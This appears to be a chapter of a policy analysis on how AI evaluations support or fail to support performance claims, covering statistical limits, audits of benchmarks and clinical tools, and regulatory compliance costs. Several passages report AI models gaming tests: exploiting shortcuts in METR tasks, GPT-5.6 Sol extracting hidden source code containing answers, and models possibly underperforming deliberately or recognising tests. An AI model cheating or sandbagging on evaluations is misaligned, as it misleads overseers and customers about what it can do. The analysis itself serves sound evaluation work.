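Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, to assess the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports specified concretely what results would have proved the developer's conclusions about the model's capabilities wrong, so readers could not tell how often a dangerous model would have received the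 same conclusion. All three models date from spring 2025, and reporting may have improved since.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest failure rate the evaluator can't rule out is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

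Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the system fails at most 1% of the time. A single failure in those 300 trials raises that limit to about 1.6%. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge each one, that is 5,000 hours of work, or about two and a half years for one person.

A failure rate that sounds small can still be too high for a system that acts very often. An agent that takes a million actions a day and fails once in 10,000 will fail about 100 times a day. That may be tolerable if the agent is sorting emails, but not if each failure could delete a customer's records.

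The rule assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and AI tests often break both conditions. Rewording one request 300 times gives far less information than 300 separate requests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a system that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. But real tasks do not come from that set. The problem is worse when someone tries to cause a failure. A safeguard that blocks 300 typical harmful requests may still fail on one that an attacker has spent a week writing.

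### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. A written exam on emergency medicine may measure recall of textbooks well but the ability to prioritise real patients badly. More trials would only measure recall more precisely.

A test's format can hide a real difference between models. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picked one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's makers later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had perhaps reached its ceiling, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

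OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several other ways a score can mislead. A score can be too high because the model saw the answers in training or found a way to trick the scorer. It can be too low because the model refused to answer, the task was impossible, or the model deliberately did badly. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the results at first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning the model could complete tasks that take a person that long. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

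A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. Either set alone can mislead, because the first shows what an attacker who defeats the safeguards could get from the model and the second shows what an ordinary user can get.

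### Why a test can find an ability but cannot rule one out

If a model breaks into a computer once under controlled conditions, the evaluator knows that it can break into that computer. To show that a model cannot, the evaluator would have to test every prompt, tool and amount of computing power that somebody might later use. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds.

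In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Researchers at Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies it with tools and organises its work. It exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The original 5% score was therefore far below the limit of the model's ability.

Newer models have the same problem. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much text to work through in a cyberattack exercise, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget tested. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound, which is sensible advice even though the company might prefer people to read the score as an upper limit.

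A failed search for an ability is some evidence that the model lacks it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the ability if it existed. Starting from even odds, a failed search that would have found the ability 90% of the time leaves the evaluator 91% confident that the model lacks it. If the search would have found it only 30% of the time, the evaluator's confidence falls to 59%. Evaluators rarely know how likely their search was to find the ability. Barnett and Thiergart say that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do.

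Evaluating a model's abilities is easier when the worry is human misuse, because evaluators only have to draw out those abilities better than likely attackers would. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose them if someone steals the model's weights. Evaluation is harder when the worry is that a system will act harmfully on its own, because it may use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out, or recognise the test and behave differently.

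A requirement to test for dangerous abilities should treat the two possible results differently. Finding a dangerous ability can justify restricting a model immediately, but a clean result supports only a limited statement, for example that ten skilled testers with a specified set of tools did not get the model to show the ability in two weeks. A law could require developers to publish that statement instead of the claim that the model is safe. Claims about average performance, such as the hospital system's, are much easier to establish, because the assessor can compare error rates on the same cases.

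### Nobody checks a calculator

People rely on calculators without checking them or knowing how they work. A critic may ask why, if that is reasonable, anyone should treat a capable AI system differently.

Durán and Formanek agree that people need not understand a computation to trust it. They argue that scientists can know a simulation's results even when it involves more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime. They name four sources of justification outside the calculation: verification and validation, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán has since extended this account from simulations to algorithms in general. On this view, a law need not require developers to explain every internal step of a model before anyone may rely on it.

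However, the comparison fails as an argument against testing. The user of a calculator can skip the check because other people have already done it. Arithmetic has agreed answers, manufacturers test their designs against them, and anyone can compare two calculators. In Durán and Formanek's terms, verification shows that a program correctly carries out its mathematical model, and validation shows that its results match the world. There is no formula for the right treatment plan, so the evidence for a system that drafts such plans must come almost entirely from validation. The objection holds for software that does one well-defined task and has passed such checks, but an agent that may meet a new task every hour has no comparable record.

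### When a track record is enough

A long record of success may seem better than any artificial test, and Goldman thinks track records may be a non-expert's best evidence. In his example, few people today could work out whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it is. Non-experts can therefore recognize the expertise of a forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things.

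A track record is good evidence when outcomes become visible, someone independent records failures as well as successes, and the system and its task stay the same. Many AI track records fail to meet at least one of these conditions. For example, a wrong legal argument may never be discovered, and developers often replace the model behind a product. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a history of success in one field can be unreliable in another.

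Records also provide little evidence about rare disasters. A year without a catastrophe is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying rate of up to three a year. This is the rule of three again, with one year in place of *n* trials. The objection therefore holds only for frequent, visible mistakes.

Where the conditions hold, one can calculate how far a verified record justifies lighter checks. Suppose an independent assessor has scored 3,000 of the hospital system's decisions and found no dangerous mistakes, which limits the rate of such mistakes to about 0.1%. If the hospital handles 200 cases a day, its nurses could review ten of them at random, or about 300 a month.

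If the system's dangerous mistakes then rose to 2%, the chance that a month's sample would contain none of them would be about 0.2%, so the hospital would almost certainly notice. If they rose only to 0.5%, the hospital would miss the change in a given month's sample 22% of the time. The hospital does 95% less reviewing but finds small declines more slowly. It should return to full review if a sample contains a dangerous mistake, or if the system gets a new model or new tools.

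The EU Code follows a similar idea when it exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside evaluation. This exemption is reasonable if someone independent has verified both the earlier model's record and the similarity. If the developer alone judges the similarity, the exemption rests on the kind of claim that moved the buyer from 50% to 55%.

### Who tests the test

If a claim needs a test, that test seems to need its own test, and so on without end. Durán and Formanek accept that trust in a simulation depends on a chain of reliable processes and admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

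Many reliabilists reply that the chain need not start. Olsson explains that the regress arises if knowledge requires justified belief, because the belief that justifies the first one needs its own justification. Reliabilists who drop this condition avoid the problem, since a reliable process can then give knowledge even if nobody has certified it. This is little help to a regulator, who has to identify which processes are reliable. Durán and Formanek also expect a researcher who thinks a verification method is reliable to be able to give reasons for thinking so.

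The later checks are often easier than the earlier ones. Medical records usually show which patients needed urgent treatment, and evaluators can check the test by running it on 20 systems with planted faults. If it catches 18, the best estimate is that bad systems pass 10% of the time, but with so few systems the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%. If it catches only ten, a pass should raise confidence from 50% to about 66% instead of 90%.

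The regress shows that no amount of verification gives certainty, so legislators should not write laws that assume it does. But the regress gives no reason to prefer the developer's unchecked claim, which is open to the same regress and rests on weaker evidence. A regulator can reasonably stop checking when another check would cost more than the mistakes it could prevent.

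## What happened when performance claims were checked

The five checks below cover programming, hospital alarms, benchmark scores and cancer screening. They show how large an error can be and where it came from. They don't show how often performance claims are false, because people tend to check claims that they doubt or that matter a great deal. Estimating that rate would require checking a random sample of claims from brochures and model reports.

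### Programmers who thought they were faster

Most earlier studies found that AI tools speed programmers up, but many set artificial tasks or counted lines of code, which can increase without the programmer getting more done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR designed to avoid both problems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it.

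The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer on tasks when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and outside machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%.

Suppose a manager uses the developers' forecast to budget for work that would take 100 hours without AI. She budgets for 76 hours, but the work takes 119. At the trial's pay rate of $150 an hour, she is about $6,450 short.

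The result applies to experts working on large, mature projects that they knew well. Before the trial, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor, the main tool in the study. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown is not a current estimate.

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

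METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record their time.

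METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Neither experiment's figure is a sound basis for a buyer's plans. The more lasting finding is that experienced developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by 39 percentage points without noticing.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. Its sepsis model recalculates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing scores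 50% and a perfect model 100%. Epic reported an AUC of 76% to 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at one university's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

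For every 1,000 hospitalisations, a hospital that trusted Epic's figures would have had about 181 patients with alerts to look into. About 22 of them would have had sepsis, and doctors would already have acted on all but about five of those cases. Another 44 patients would have had sepsis without any alert.

Epic had data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but the way it defined sepsis was a problem. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is a good sign that a doctor suspects infection, but it is useless as an early warning to that doctor. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that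 the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic's performance figure could therefore be correct without showing a hospital considering the model whether it would detect sepsis before doctors did.

The Michigan figure may not hold at other hospitals either. External checks of this first version produced AUCs from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

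Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different kind of model that uses a clinical definition of sepsis and that Epic's customers train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with the 83% to 86% Epic had reported, and it performed better than the first version at every site.

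Epic's accuracy claim held up this time, but the alarm has serious limits. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before the blood count that the model needs. The study was also not designed to measure whether the alerts save lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, so a hospital needs to know which version a claim describes. It could not have used the supplier's name to tell the weak figure from the sound one, because both came from Epic.

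### Coding tests with faulty marking

Buyers often compare coding models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 500 tasks from open-source software projects. Three engineers reviewed each task before the release. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fault was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. By early 2026, the best score was 80.9%.

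OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and models are more likely to fail a faulty task than a sound one. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, but nobody audited the other 362.

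The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. One test failed any repair that lacked a function named "get_annotation", although the description did not mention that name. Flaws like this make models look worse than they are. The audit had little chance of finding the opposite flaw, a test so lenient that bad code passes, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, and models tend to pass tasks with lenient tests.

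OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, and each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and the software version that introduced it in its written reasoning.

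If no model could fairly pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best models were already close to that limit, so further gains could have reflected memorization more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), and engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). The comparable figure from the earlier audit is 16.4%, which is also a share of all tasks, rather than 59.4%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faulty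 task that the filter didn't flag.

A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, at least 56 of its passes were on tasks that one review called broken, or at least 105 by the other review's count. Some of these tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

On the first benchmark, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That is a difference of 30 tasks, far fewer than the 82 flawed ones. A company that paid more for the higher-scoring model may have bought one that had only memorized more of the test. It could guard against this by trying both models on 50 recent repairs from its private code. A sample of 50 would reveal a large difference between the models, but not one of six points.

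### One model, several scores

A score also depends on the software around the model and on what counts as a success. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling with a score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that score and another of 62.7%.

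The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

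| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098 | 98.6%, at a cost of $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, at a cost of $40,705 | 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, at a cost of $49,791 | 96.7%, at a cost of $23,457 |

Both results are genuine. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its own supplier's tools. Confusion began when people compared scores from the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

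OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled the company. The company then tried its own harness, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Both settings are sensible for ordinary use, but a supplier that looks for better settings only after a bad score will tend to end up with flattering results.

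The most relevant score for a buyer comes from the set-up it will use. The 62.7% is more relevant to a company that runs Astra through a generic interface so that it can easily change supplier. ARC Prize's best Standard run also cost 39% more than its best run with the adapter. Neither score is much of a guide to performance on office work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

Shortcuts had already roughly halved METR's figure for GPT-5.4, and cheating caused an even wider spread in its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon at which the newer model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

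METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). If METR excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rises to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). That interval is so wide because hardly any evidence remains on several of the longest tasks. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

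A company might want to give the model projects that take a person two weeks, or 80 hours. On the highest estimate the model would usually succeed, and on the lowest it would usually fail. The lowest of the three estimates is the most relevant, despite its uncertainty, because a customer has no use for a program that passes its tests by reading the answers.

METR published all three figures and said which rule it normally uses, so readers could judge for themselves. But its independence was limited, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

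### A claim that held

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Some cancers, called interval cancers, still appear between screenings, and these tend to be aggressive. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial AI system, Transpara, on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancers. They calculated that AI could have helped radiologists detect up to 19.3% of these cancers at screening.

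There was good reason for caution, partly because one co-author came from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. Every woman in the sample had cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms, and the threshold behind the 19.3% figure would flag about a tenth of all women screened. The researchers called the result a theoretical estimate and wanted a study of AI in actual screening.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Cancer charities and public funds paid for the trial.

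Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report that AI support in cancer screening reduced the number of screen readings by 44.2%, from 109,692 to 61,248. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, reports that AI support also raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women without a significant rise in false positives. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller difference, 6.1 with AI against 5.1 without, which fell just short of statistical significance according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

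Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which took two years of follow-up to count. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). To pass, the trial had to rule out AI support being more than 20% worse than the usual method. It passed because the upper end of the interval was 18% worse. Screening also caught a larger share of cancers with AI, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without.

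Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers in a trial of AI, 82 against 93, without mentioning that chance could easily explain the difference. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, so the announcement slightly overstated a sound result.

A programme that screens 100,000 women with the usual method might have 176 interval cancers. The 2021 estimate implies that AI would prevent about 34 of them. The trial's best estimate is 21, but its uncertainty range runs from 62 fewer cancers to 32 more. The reduction in work, roughly 91,000 readings, is much more certain.

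The MASAI trial supports using one radiologist instead of two for lower-risk examinations, but not removing both, since a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version may well be better, but it would send different women to a second reader, and MASAI did not test that change.

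### How an inflated claim shows itself

A buyer could have noticed most of these problems without repeating anyone's study.

Selection is the most general of these problems. It can raise or lower a reported figure, and it led METR's second experiment to understate the benefit of AI. A buyer should ask how many cases were eligible, how many the developer counted, and why it excluded the rest.

Claims about time saved or quality gained warrant caution when they are self-reported. METR (2026), which surveyed AI users in May, considers surveys cheap and useful but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The developers in the 2025 trial also reported their own hours, but they did so one task at a time, and the researchers compared the tasks done with AI to those done without it. People seem to be much better at recording how long a task took than at judging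 how long it would have taken without AI.

Contamination is harder for an outsider to detect, but it is reasonable to suspect it if the test was public before the developer trained the model, or if the model succeeds at tasks whose instructions leave out something essential. Epic's first model had a similar problem because its inputs included antibiotics, which revealed part of the answer. A buyer of any system can ask what information it had during the test that it would not have at the same point in real use.

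Results are more credible when the evaluator chose the scoring rule before seeing them. MASAI's protocol specified the main outcome, which left little room to promote a more favorable one later. A developer that chooses the rule afterwards should also publish the results under the alternatives, as METR did.

None of these signs proves a claim is false. But a developer already knows how it chose its sample, who measured the results, whether the test was public and when it settled the scoring rule. A law that requires developers to publish performance results could also require them to disclose these facts.

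## Estimating what compliance costs

A developer could publish most of those facts cheaply, because it already has them. Other duties require new staff, new tests or an outside auditor. The compliance cost of a requirement is the money and staff time it adds to what the developer would have spent anyway. Published estimates range from less than 0.1% of a project's budget to more than the whole budget, and much of that range comes from what the estimators chose to count.

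### Building an estimate

An estimator lists what the rule makes people do and how many hours each duty takes, then subtracts the hours the developer already spends on the same work. Multiplying the remaining hours by a wage gives the in-house cost, and outside fees come on top. Suppose a law requires a safety framework, incident reports and a yearly audit (the figures are invented):

| Duty | Hours needed, first year | Hours worked anyway | Extra hours, first year | Extra hours, each later year |
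|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and update the framework | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 100 |
| Set up and run incident reporting | 600 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Help the auditor | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 2,100 | 900 | 1,200 | 700 |

At $150 an hour, the extra staff time costs $180,000 in the first year and $105,000 in each later year. If the auditor charges $400,000 a year, the totals are $580,000 and $505,000. Failing to subtract the existing work would raise the first-year estimate to $715,000. The $580,000 first-year cost is 0.6% of the annual budget for a developer that spends $100 million, but 11.6% for one that spends $5 million.

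The hardest step is subtracting the work a developer would have done without the law, because nobody can observe it. When several laws overlap, work already done to comply with one also has to be subtracted from the cost of the others. A company that has written a framework for California needs few extra hours to write one for Illinois, so adding up separate estimates for each state counts the same work more than once.

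Counting hours also misses the added costs when a rule changes what a company buys. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a policy paper on using AI to comply with rules, cites an estimate that, when a company builds a nuclear plant, quality requirements make up 41% of what it pays for steel and 23% of what it pays for concrete.

### One study, several percentages

The best-known European estimate is that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. It covers the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses students, not its rules for general-purpose models described earlier.

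Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that meeting five requirements would cost €29,277 for a typical AI system, or 17% of its €170,000 development cost. The requirements cover training data (€2,763), documentation (€4,390), information to users (€3,627), human oversight (€7,764), and robustness and accuracy (€10,733). The estimate appears in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS and two other firms wrote for the European Commission.

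That is the cost for a company that does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and learning to cut it by about 36% by 2025, to about €18,700, or 11%.

The Commission went further in its own impact assessment of April 2021. It assumed that suppliers already make sure their products work, so it left out the cost of robustness and accuracy for companies that follow standard practice, and it counted human oversight as a cost to the customer. The other three requirements add up to €10,780, which the Commission reduced to €6,000 to €7,000 by subtracting the cost of existing practice. It called this 4–5% of the development cost, but it works out to 3.5% to 4.1%.

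The Commission's figure is a reasonable estimate of what a careful supplier pays, but it is not the full cost of the rule. It excludes oversight, which the Commission put at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. A supplier may also have tested its product without testing what the law requires or the customer needs, as Epic did with its first sepsis alarm.

None of these percentages includes certification. For systems that need an outside assessor, Renda and colleagues estimated 150 hours of in-house paperwork at €32 an hour, plus €18,200 for about 50 hours of the assessor's time, for a total of €23,000. The total falls to €16,800 if the product already goes through a similar procedure. A company might also have to set up a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures that an assessor audits every year.

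| What the estimate counts | Cost | Share of €170,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All five requirements, if the company does none of the work already | €29,277 | 17% |
| All five, after existing practice and learning | about €18,700 | 11% |
| Data, documentation and information only, after existing practice | €6,000–7,000 | about 4% |
| Outside certification of one system (additional) | €16,800–23,000 | 10–14% |
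| A new quality management system (additional) | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | 114–194%, then 42% a year |

The assumed wage of €32 an hour is another weak point. Most experts at a workshop on the certification estimates thought it too low for AI specialists. Labour makes up €10,977 of the €29,277, so doubling the wage would raise the 17% to about 24%. Renda and colleagues also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, because these vary so much between companies.

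### How 17% became €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry American think tank ITIF, published a much larger estimate in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also wrote that a small or medium-sized firm using one high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

Three of the CEPS study's researchers, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They believed that the Center had multiplied their 17% by the highest estimate of all European investment in AI. This wrongly applied the cost to every AI system, although the researchers had assumed that 10% would be high-risk and the Commission expected 5% to 15%. It also wrongly assumed that no company already did any of the required work.

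The study's yearly estimates for the EU from 2021 to 2025 add up to between €1.0 billion and €2.4 billion, so the mistaken figure of €31 billion is about 13 times the upper total. Mueller later said that the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The Center had classed sectors making up 35% of the economy, by value, as high-risk. But if 35% of systems were high-risk, the study's upper total would rise only to about €8.5 billion. CEPS also objected to counting whole sectors, since the Act covers particular uses within them.

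Mueller's €400,000 figure is easier to defend. CEPS thinks he added the highest set-up cost of a quality management system, €330,000, to the cost of maintaining it for a year. The total is a fair upper limit on first-year costs for a firm that has no such system. Commission staff said that including the set-up cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already have one, but a new company with a single product may still need to set one up.

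The Center's estimate also left out effects it considered unquantifiable. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) lists deterred investment, slower digitisation and the emigration of entrepreneurs. These could be real costs, but they don't justify a multiplication error in the part the Center did quantify.

Later sources have repeated the 17% figure without its conditions. DataGuidance's headline puts compliance at 17% of "total AI investment costs", as if the rule covered all AI. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) write that compliance could take up to 17% of "the total expense of an AI system", but the study's denominator was the cost of development, which excludes the expense of running the system for years afterwards. They cite a 2021 work by Laurer and colleagues, apparently the clarification itself. The larger number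 also still appears in the title of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

Claims about savings need the same checks. A user on Futurium, a discussion site run by the Commission, wrote that the EU's digital simplification package should save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The package also covers other digital laws, so that figure is not the saving from changes to the AI Act alone. The €5 billion is also about twice the study's upper estimate of what the Act's high-risk requirements would cost the EU from 2021 to 2025.

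### What testing a frontier model might add

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated compliance costs for developers of general-purpose models. The Future Society, a non-profit, was arguing for stricter rules when it published the analysis, a few days before negotiators agreed on the Act. The estimates are based on the European Parliament's draft, not the final law. The Future Society considered that draft the most demanding version under discussion.

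The estimate for a model trained with 10^24 operations has three parts:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five extra staff work for three months at San Francisco salaries, three of them at €200,000 a year and two at about €425,000.
- **External evaluation, €101,162.** One month costs about €92,000, including ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, the developer's staff who help them, and a flat fee of €30,000. The Future Society added 10% because one model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation.
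- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** The Future Society took this mainly from the CEPS figures.

Compliance costs about €824,000 in total, against an investment of €60.7 million in the model. The Future Society gives this as 1.34%, apparently because it divides by the investment plus the compliance cost. Compliance costs 1.36% of the investment alone.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, The Future Society lengthened the internal work to more than five months and the external evaluation to three, and assumed that 90% of such models would fail the first time. The cost of compliance less than doubles, to about €1.41 million, while the investment grows 33-fold, to €1.99 billion, so compliance falls to 0.07% of the investment.

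That result depends heavily on the denominator. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips and other hardware, about €1.94 billion, toward a single model, although a company can reuse the hardware. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of training with 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. The €1.41 million compliance cost is about 1.5% of that amount, roughly 20 times The Future Society's percentage. Cheaper computing since then would raise the share further for a training run of the same size.

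Testing may also cost more than The Future Society budgeted. Its list of costs has no separate item for the computing power that tests use. ARC Prize spent about $176,000 on the six runs of GPT-6 Astra described earlier, which covered a single benchmark. The Future Society budgets about €216,000, including staff, for three months of external evaluation of the largest model in its estimate, not counting any repeat evaluation.

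Stronger claims need more trials, so a cheap evaluation usually supports only a modest conclusion. As calculated earlier, showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 cases could take 5,000 hours of expert judgment. At the €400 an hour that Renda and colleagues used as an assessor's rate for testing, this would cost €2 million, more than The Future Society's estimate of the entire compliance bill for the largest model.

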